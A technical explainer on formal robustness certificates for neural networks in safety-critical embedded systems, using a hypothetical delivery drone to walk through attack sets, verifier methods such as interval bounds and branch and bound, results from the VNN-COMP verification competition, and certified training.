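# Formal robustness certification for safety-critical embedded systems, and why it does not cover open-ended attacks

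## What a robustness certificate claims and what an embedded system needs

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, for every input in a stated set. Researchers began to look for such proofs after 2013, when it became clear that tiny alterations to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can change an otherwise accurate network's answer. The proofs matter most for networks inside vehicles, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong answer can injure someone. The word "certificate" tends to obscure the fact that a proof covers only the alterations someone specified beforehand, and an attacker can use others.

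### Embedded systems and the example drone

An embedded system is a computer inside a larger device and dedicated to that device's work, such as the controller of a car's brakes or of an insulin pump. It is safety-critical if its failure can cause physical harm. Its designers choose the processor early and usually keep it for the life of the product. Memory and electrical power are scarce, and a flight computer cannot rent more computation as a web service can. Every answer has a deadline, and a correct answer that arrives late may be no more useful than a wrong one. In most safety-critical industries, an authority must also accept the product before anyone may use it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, lists memory limits, computing limits and the need for deterministic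 behaviour among the obstacles to putting learned components into aircraft.

A hypothetical delivery drone, called the example drone below, illustrates these limits, using round numbers to simplify the arithmetic. Its camera produces a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and a neural network labels the landing spot in that image as clear, occupied by a person, or blocked by an object. The drone must decide every 50 milliseconds. One pass through the network takes 5 milliseconds, so ten passes use all of that time and leave none for steering.

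### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

The drone's network is a classifier. For an input x, it computes one score per class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and its output f(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. If "clear" scores 6.2, "person" 3.1 and "object" 0.4, the output is "clear" with a margin of 3.1.

The margin measures the distance between scores, not how far the image has to change before the order of the scores does, so a large margin does not by itself show that a classifier is safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, plots the margin of a ResNet-56 (a common 56-layer image classifier) around one small photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the same distance as changing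 only one colour value in one pixel by 18 of its 255 steps.

The image on the far side of that boundary is an adversarial example, an input with a small, carefully chosen alteration that makes the classifier err. Someone who has the network can find one without much difficulty. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would shrink the margin, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the classification changes. Brau and colleagues point out that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can pass a long trial with ordinary camera noise and still have an adversarial example close to nearly every image in the trial. They use the word "attack" for convenience, and note that the mathematics applies whether or not anyone intends the alteration.

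### Why a defence that survives testing proves little

Testing a defence against every known attack and reporting how often it holds has a poor record as a way to establish robustness. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen more defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a case that explains part of this pattern. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven seemed strong because they obscured the slope that attacks follow. The weak points were still there, and researchers got past all seven by approximating the slope in other ways. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025),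 in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also had language-model agents attack 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent of early 2025 succeeded against 21% of them, so the next successful attack does not have to come from a human expert.

This pattern is too regular to be explained by bad luck or careless authors. A claim that a network is robust covers every altered image in some set, while a test examines only a few of them. If each of the 150,528 numbers in one of the example drone's images can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are roughly 10^71,820 possible images. At 5 milliseconds each, a full day of testing covers about 17 million. An attack algorithm searches far more effectively than a random test, but its failure to find an image that fools the network doesn't show that none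 exists.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, has held up better than most defences but has the same gap. It is meant to minimise the worst loss within a set of alterations, but the attack algorithm used in training only approximates that worst case. Brau and colleagues therefore class it as a method that improves a network's robustness without certifying it.

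### The claim and its four parts

A certificate replaces the search by a proof. Let S(x) be the attack set of x, meaning the set of altered inputs that the proof covers. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ in S(x): f(x′) = f(x).

When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, the condition is instead that the outputs at x and x′ differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

A robustness certificate's claim is meaningful only when the network, the input, the attack set and the property are all specified. An error in any of them can go unnoticed.

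A certificate has to cover the network as it runs on the device. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes "false certificates", cases where a tool proves robustness in one kind of arithmetic but the network runs in another and classifies a nearby input differently.

The input in a robustness certificate is one particular image. A proof about a photograph in the test set does not carry over to the frame that the camera takes tomorrow. That frame needs its own proof, which requires a lot of computation with some methods. In one experiment, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) used 2,000 random samples per image, which would take 10 seconds on the example drone, or 200 decision periods. The usual alternative is to certify a test set in the laboratory and treat the result as a statistic about future frames, which is weaker than a proof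 about each one.

The attack set is most often a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and under ℓ1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. With only two values to alter, the three balls are a square, a circle and a diamond. With the 150,528 values in the drone's image, they are far less alike. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every value move by eight steps at once. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 lets one value move by half its range, but if the change is spread evenly over the image, each value moves by only about a third of a step. A certificate therefore has to state the norm as well as the radius.

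The property, finally, is sameness of output. It is not correctness, and much of the confusion about certificates starts here.

### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a given network. Its task comes down to one number, the smallest margin that the original answer y = f(x) has anywhere in the attack set:

m(x) = the minimum, over all x′ in S(x), of F_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x′).

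If m(x) is above zero, no other class can overtake y and the network is robust at x. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that attacks and verifiers bound m(x) from opposite sides. An attack finds an altered input, and the margin there is an upper bound on m(x). A verifier computes a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, the network is proved robust at x, and if an attack finds a negative margin, its input is a counterexample. If neither happens, it remains unknown whether the network is robust at x.

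A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. Most verifiers achieve soundness by overestimating the set of internal states the network can reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the calculation may include states that no real input produces, but must never omit one that some real input does. Some methods weaken soundness to a high probability, for instance 99.9%. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. A safety argument cannot give up soundness, because an unsound verifier can approve unsafe networks, whereas an incomplete one leaves some safe networks unapproved by answering "unknown".

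Results usually appear as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a stated radius. Suppose the drone's network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the verifier certifies 600, of which 570 are correctly labeled. The certified accuracy is 57%. The true share of images that are both correctly labeled and robust is at least 57% and may well be higher, because an "unknown" result from the verifier counts as a failure.

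For the 30 images that are certified but misclassified, the proof guarantees that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns one fixed class for everything. Every input earns a certificate, but the classifier is useless. They also point out that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, because the proof measures only the distance to the nearest change of class and does not establish which side of the boundary is correct. True labels expose such cases in the laboratory, but they are not available in flight.

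*When Certificates Fail* (2026) makes a related argument about neural interfaces, which decode a user's intent from nervous system signals. For these devices, a valid bound on how far the scores can move may be too loose to show that the device still does what the user wants, and a change that is small by the chosen norm may still matter a good deal to the user.

### Certificate and approval

Engineers in regulated industries use the word "certification" differently. *Article 3 Definitions* (2009), from a European aviation regulation that has since lapsed, defines it as recognition that a product, part, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements, along with the issue of a document attesting to this. Article 11 of the successor, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), requires a type certificate for the design of a product. The passage, which the EU's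 aviation safety agency (EASA) reprints in *SECTION I* (2018), deals with aircraft other than unmanned ones, so the example drone would come under separate provisions. Aviation also has a separate word, "qualification", for showing that a single piece of software or hardware meets its standards.

Here, "certificate" means the mathematical proof, and "approval" means an authority's acceptance of a product for use. A certificate covers one network around one input for one list of alterations, which is much less than an approval requires. Vidot and colleagues summarise the European requirement for aircraft systems as safe performance of the intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. They note that a certificate can be evidence towards an approval, but it supports only part of what an applicant has to show.

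Cullen and colleagues worry that the shared vocabulary is itself harmful, because a buyer who hears "certified" and "guaranteed" may drop other precautions. They acknowledge the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, but reply that complacency may do more harm than the guarantee does good. They don't measure that harm. Their complaint is about how certificates are labelled, so it applies much less to a certificate that fully states its network, input, attack set and property.

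### Open-ended attacks

An open-ended attack is one that need not come from any set fixed in advance. Three examples show how such an attack can fall entirely outside what a certificate covers.

An attacker can put an unforeseen object into the scene, such as a patterned sheet on the landing spot. Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks of this kind, in which black and white stickers on road signs defeat a sign classifier and printed eyeglass frames defeat face recognition. A sticker changes few pixels but by a large amount, so the altered image lies far outside a small ℓ∞ ball around the clean one.

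An attacker can spoof a sensor, for example by replacing the camera's signal with a recording of an empty field. The network correctly labels the recording "clear", and the certificate for that frame may be valid, even though the frame does not show the ground below.

An attacker can also induce a fault in the chip by disturbing its supply voltage until a stored weight changes. The drone then computes a different function from f, so the proof about f no longer applies to it.

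Ordinary attackers do not limit themselves to changes within a norm ball. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, where researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Changes outside a norm ball can also occur without an attacker. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls the usual threat models narrow and artificial compared with rain, fog and man-made changes to a scene, and lists guarantees against threats unseen in training as a pressing need.

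### Three senses of "infeasible"

People often call certification against open-ended attacks infeasible, and the word can mean three different things.

Certifying robustness to open-ended attacks can be logically impossible. If the attack set contains every possible image, the condition f(x′) = f(x) requires the network to give every image the same answer. A drone that must tell a person from an empty lawn has to give different answers for the two, so no useful classifier can meet that condition, regardless of computing power.

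It can mean computationally out of reach. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* judges that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text. A faster chip, a better algorithm or a smaller network can overturn claims of this sort.

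It can also mean that no authority accepts the evidence. In 2021, Vidot and colleagues expected the European regulation to stay as it was, but found that the aviation standards of the time gave too little guidance for a complete demonstration with a learned component. Somebody has to write and adopt a standard to remove that obstacle, because mathematics cannot. For the example drone, the answers can differ even for a single frame. A proof against one-step changes to every pixel value is logically possible. Whether it can be completed in 50 milliseconds depends on the network and the method, and whether an authority would give it any weight depends on that authority's rules.

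## Proving that a trained network resists a bounded perturbation

How hard it is to find a positive lower bound on the margin depends on the network's architecture, and most networks that verifiers handle are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, and each neuron then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear formula, and its minimum over a box of inputs would be simple to calculate. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, so the linear formula that applies to a given input depends on which neurons output zero.

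### An example small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, whose margin is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.05.

The two ranges form a rectangle around the point (0.2, 0.2), like an ℓ∞ ball but with one side longer. The task is to prove that y > 0 everywhere in it. The centre gives y = 0.35 and the corners give 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55. All five values are positive, but they don't prove that y is positive at every other point in the rectangle.

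Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Over the rectangle, a runs from 0.1 to 0.7 and b from −0.3 to 0.3. Since a is never negative, the first neuron outputs ReLU(a) = a. A neuron like this, whose input keeps the same sign over the whole attack set, is called stable. The second neuron is unstable because b can be negative or positive. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe unstable neurons as the main place where verifiers lose precision, and in this example the second neuron causes all the difficulty.

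### Exact encoding

One approach is to write the network down as a list of constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether constraints joined by "and" and "or" have a solution. With t standing for ReLU(b), the second neuron becomes

(b ≤ 0 and t = 0) or (b ≥ 0 and t = b).

The engineer then adds the opposite of what she wants to prove, y ≤ 0. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds, which is why verifiers often report a successful proof as "unsat" (unsatisfiable).

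A mixed-integer solver minimises a linear formula in which some variables must be whole numbers. For this solver, the "or" becomes a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

t ≥ 0, t ≥ b, t ≤ 0.3δ, t ≤ b + 0.3(1 − δ).

The constraints force t = 0 when δ = 0 and t = b when δ = 1. Minimising y under them gives its true minimum, 0.05, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, which completes the proof.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early solver for this problem. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems, by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output disagree. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Its best-known test was a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks called ACAS Xu. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification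 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that those proofs originally took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. They showed how to encode 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete, as a network. In 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

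Here 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", a single neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Network inputs can also be fractions, so each variable needs two more neurons, combined as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all of these quantities zero solves the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, which nobody has found in half a century.

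The competition includes a benchmark built on this idea, with formulas of up to 100 variables, and the results show how poorly a worst-case theorem describes typical cases. Three of the seven tools solved all 100 instances. The French tool PyRAT found a solution in all 50 instances that had one, but proved that no solution existed in only 9 of the other 50. Such a proof has to rule out every point rather than find a single counterexample.

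Incomplete verifiers also face a computational limit. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius. Every fast method must therefore give bounds that are far too loose on some networks.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit and pushes these limits through the network one layer at a time. In the example, ReLU(a) lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and ReLU(b) between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible y is then

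0.1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.25.

This bound is sound, since y is never below −0.25, but it does not show whether y is positive. It is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons' values as independent, although both depend on x₁. The first neuron equals 0.1 only when x₁ = 0, and the second equals 0.3 only when x₁ = 0.4, so no single input can produce both values. In a network with many layers, such contradictions accumulate from layer to layer.

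### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU by straight lines that enclose it. If b runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(b) lies on or below the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which is

ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, this becomes ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 0.15. Substituting it into y and writing everything in terms of the inputs gives

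y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where the bound is −0.05. This is much tighter than −0.25 because the two x₁ terms now partly cancel, but it is still not a proof. At this input, the relaxation allows the second neuron to output 0.1, although its real output is ReLU(−0.1) = 0.

CROWN, published in 2018, carries out this substitution backwards through a network of any depth, and DeepPoly works in much the same way. α-CROWN refines the method by improving the lower lines. Any line αb with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(b), so the verifier can adjust α for each unstable neuron to raise the final bound as far as it can. This does not help in our example because the formula for y subtracts the second ReLU, so only the upper line matters, and that line is fixed.

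### Branch and bound

The missing 0.1 comes from not knowing the sign of b, so the natural remedy is to treat the two signs separately.

If b ≤ 0, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.05, which is at least 0.05.

If b ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals b and y = 2x₂ − 0.05, which is at least 0.15.

Every point of the rectangle belongs to at least one of the cases, so y is at least 0.05 everywhere. The property is proved.

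Branch and bound repeats this step on larger networks. It computes a bound, stops if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits an unstable neuron and tries again on each half. A network with n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ branches. Even an ACAS Xu network, with only 300 neurons, has about 10⁹⁰ conceivable combinations of signs, and verifiers succeed only because most branches reach a positive bound after relatively few splits.

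The tool α,β-CROWN combines this search with linear relaxation on a graphics processor (GPU), where it can bound many branches at the same time. The β refers to how it includes the condition from each split in the calculation of the bound. In the worked example, the condition b ≤ 0 removed the second ReLU, and the bound then held over the entire rectangle. In a larger network, such a condition also shrinks the set of inputs that a branch has to cover.

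A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts x₁'s range into four equal pieces, even plain interval bounds are enough to prove that y ≥ 0.05 on each piece. This works well for two inputs or for ACAS Xu's five. For the example drone, halving every input's range would produce 2^150,528 pieces, so verifiers for images split neurons instead.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Growth in cost for l layers of w neurons | Usual sign of failure |
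|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.25 | lw² | "unknown", with a very low bound |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 | lw³ | "unknown" |
| Branch and bound | 0.05 | up to 2^(lw) | timeout |
| Exact encoding | 0.05 | up to 2^(lw) | timeout |

The growth rates are those that Li and colleagues give for each family.

### Choosing a method and reading its failures

For a controller with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons, an exact solver or input splitting will usually determine whether the network resists the perturbation. For an image classifier, it makes sense to try an attack first, then linear relaxation, then branch and bound. An attack takes little time, and if it finds a counterexample, there is no need to attempt a proof. Interval bounds are worth trying when speed matters most, or on a network trained to suit them.

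Verifiers don't always need to go beyond the second step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. It came ninth of thirteen, ahead of four tools that were more elaborate. It is meant partly as a baseline for non-specialists.

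If a complete verifier times out, the question is still open, and more time or a faster machine may settle it. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", running it again will give the same result, so a tighter method is needed. A bound just below zero, with no successful attack, suggests that a few splits may be enough, as in the example. If the bound is below zero by hundreds of times the ordinary margin, splitting is unlikely to help, and the network probably has to change.

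Difficulty also depends on how the network is written, so a timeout is weak evidence that a network is fragile. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of a benchmark containing both original and rewritten networks, and PyRAT solved 35.0%.

A wrong answer gives no warning of any kind, since a false proof looks the same as a real one.

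### What the annual competition measures

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 the organisers ran all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machine types, one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and two with a single GPU each. Those who proposed a benchmark chose its time limits, which could total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

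Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. On the 16 benchmarks of the regular track, the ranking was α,β-CROWN (1,566.9 points), NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 12 of the 16. Another nine benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted for, formed an extended track. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, which may have helped it, although its rivals could study them in advance.

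The table gives a selection of α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark, 2025 | Parameters | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
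| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 100% |

An instance counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample, so a verifier can solve a high share of instances without proving any network robust. On the traffic-sign networks, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 instances by showing that the network was not robust. The shares are not certified accuracies either. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that basic CROWN could already prove robust, and the selection for the vision transformers also leaves out images that an attack could break, so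 the remaining images are deliberately hard. But safeNLP's tiny networks supply 1,080 of the regular track's 2,699 instances, so α,β-CROWN's overall share of 95% makes verification look easier than it is for images.

The 2026 competition, whose organisers announced the results in July, was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks, six extended ones and 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues again rank α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck, a newcomer, then PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. Evidently, a competitive verifier no longer takes years to write. Whether to trust such a verifier depends on how people would notice its mistakes.

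### Wrong answers

One can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. There is no comparable check for a claim of proof, and in the competition such a claim usually counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

SoundnessBench shows how many false proofs scoring can miss. In 2025, all 50 of its instances contained counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding, so every claim of proof was presumably an error. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18, and both tools received points for them under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples. The organisers had found that rounding could make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another, so they also recounted the results with a tolerance of one millionth. NeuralSAT's total of wrong answers then rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20, increases equal to the number of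 proofs each had claimed.

The CIFAR-100 results contain a similar conflict. NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, a total of 219 answers to 200 questions, so at least 19 were wrong. NNV won the benchmark under the strict rule, but with the tolerance, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to −1,140 points. This may be because one of NNV's methods, meant for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees, according to its team. SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose author calls its proofs unsound, went from 55 wrong answers to 437. The recount found no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN.

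The organisers changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample must lie exactly inside the attack set. It can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's output, computed on a fixed reference system, violates the property without any tolerance. If the violation depends on a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the opposing proof stands. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference system also rounds its calculations.

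A better solution would be for a verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, an engineer who relies on a certificate also relies on tens of thousands of lines of research code. Running two verifiers that share no code and comparing their answers is a reasonable precaution, though both may still make the same mistake.

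### Attempts to reduce the cost

Three papers from 2026 try to make proofs cheaper or tighter without resorting to a full search.

Semidefinite relaxation starts from another exact description of a ReLU. For an input b and an output t, the conditions t ≥ 0, t ≥ b and t(t − b) = 0 hold only if t = ReLU(b). The last condition contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The method puts all such products into a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), not that each entry equal the product it represents. Solvers can handle this weaker problem, and its bounds are usually tighter than those of linear relaxation. However, the method is slow, and its bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

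It has also required a separate run for every wrong class. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, that means 999 optimisations per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replace them with one. They add a switch βⱼ for each wrong class j, require that exactly one switch be on, and minimise

(score of the right class) − Σⱼ βⱼ × (score of class j).

The combined problem provably has the same minimum as the worst of the separate problems, so its solution selects the most dangerous class. This proof applies only to the exact problems. The relaxed version can be looser, so further constraints are added to tighten it. Stable neurons are also removed from the matrix. Combining the problems saves more runs as the number of classes grows. For the example drone, which has three classes, it would replace two runs with one.

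*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes a method that runs fast verifiers first and passes only the unproved images to slower ones. This is safe because each image needs only one sound proof, from any verifier. In an example on MNIST's handwritten digits, a semidefinite verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images. Running a linear method first cut the time to 72 minutes and raised the share to 36%. At most 48% could be robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

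The gain in certified images is surprising, since a tighter method ought to prove whatever a looser one proves. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to finish its calculation. The linear method certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite method 22%, and the cascade 36%, which would mean that the two methods had no certified images in common. If so, much of the improvement comes from the solver failing on easy cases, and a more reliable solver would gain less from the cascade. The time savings should apply more widely. However, a single unsound verifier anywhere in a cascade makes the whole result unsound.

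Proof sharing tries to reuse work. Suppose a verifier has shown that every state inside a certain box at layer k leads to the right answer. If a later question about the same image produces a range of states that fits inside this box, called a template, the verifier can stop at layer k. Das and colleagues model the speed-up for a network of L layers as

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of questions that fit a template and c is the relative cost of making and checking templates. With a template halfway through the network and c = 0.05, a share of 60% gives a speed-up of 1.33. If the share is 10%, there is no gain at all.

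The limit comes from unstable neurons, because a template has to include every neuron that is unstable in any of the questions it covers. If different questions make different neurons unstable, the template becomes so broad that the verifier can no longer prove anything about it. Das and colleagues find that the potential for reuse varies widely between networks and training methods. Their tool estimates this potential beforehand and skips templates where they would not help, which made it 1.13 times as fast on average as the previous way of using templates. That saved seven hours on their set of problems, but it doesn't change which networks can be verified. It would not help the drone in flight either, because each template belongs to one image and the camera produces a new image every 50 milliseconds.

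### The largest networks and radii

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition table and takes 150,528 input values, the same number that the example drone's camera produces. The 17 proofs show that size alone does not rule out verification, but their scope is narrow. The attack sets range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and the benchmark description omits how far each pixel may move. There were only 18 questions, with six hours allowed in total, an average of 20 minutes each.

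The best evidence on radii comes from a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026. He trained six image classifiers to be certifiable and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All the radii are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
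| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Because of the timeouts, the experiment cannot show which network is more robust at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the ordinary network's, but if every image that timed out were robust, it would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the ordinary network. The 2,994 timeouts also used about 35 days of computing time.

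These networks fall far short of the perception systems in vehicles and aircraft. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels, and the drone's images have 49 times as many. At 8/255, a change that is still hard to see, the best of the classifiers misclassifies more than two-fifths of unaltered images and is certified on barely a third. For object detection, the competition uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, with 52 × 52 images and a much smaller main network, and a proof requires only that at least one predicted box still match the object. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as VGG-16, and more than a third of their instances remained unsolved at a radius of a single step.

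Branch and bound has to be run in the laboratory, because a typical limit of 100 seconds per image is 2,000 of the drone's decision periods. Interval bounds would meet the drone's deadline. Computing a centre and a spread through each layer takes about as long as two ordinary passes, or 10 milliseconds on the drone. But on a network trained in the ordinary way, the bounds are nearly always too loose to prove anything.

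## Building a network that can be certified

Interval bounds fail on most networks because ordinary training does nothing to keep them tight. Certification is therefore easier when an engineer can still choose the network. She can train it so that a verifier's bound succeeds, or build it from layers that cannot amplify a change in the input. If she has to keep an existing network, she can run it on many noisy copies of the input and take a majority vote. All of these methods usually reduce ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Voting also greatly increases running time.

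### Training on a bound of the worst-case loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gets an image wrong. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss,

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(F_j(x) − F_y(x))),

which approaches zero as the score of the correct class y rises above the others. For a robust network, the quantity to reduce is the highest loss that any input in the attack set can produce. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so every practical method trains on an approximation.

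Suppose the example drone's network gives an image of an empty lawn a margin of 3.1. Counting only the runner-up class, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−3.1)), or about 0.04. An attack finds an altered image with a margin of 1, where the loss is 0.31. Interval bounds show only that the margin never falls below −2, which corresponds to a loss of 2.13, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 2.13. Adversarial training minimises the lower figure, while strict certified training minimises the upper one. Once the upper figure drops below ln 2, about 0.69, the lower bound on the margin is positive and the image is certified.

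Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training on plain intervals, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP), even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. One of the two explanations they cite, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN, for instance, chooses the lower line for an unstable neuron by comparing how far the neuron's range extends on either side of zero. A tiny change in a weight can switch the line and make the bound jump. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not show where these jumps will occur.

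Mao and colleagues found that training on interval bounds also makes those bounds tighter. This happens because the training penalises weights that create contradictions like the one in the two-neuron example.

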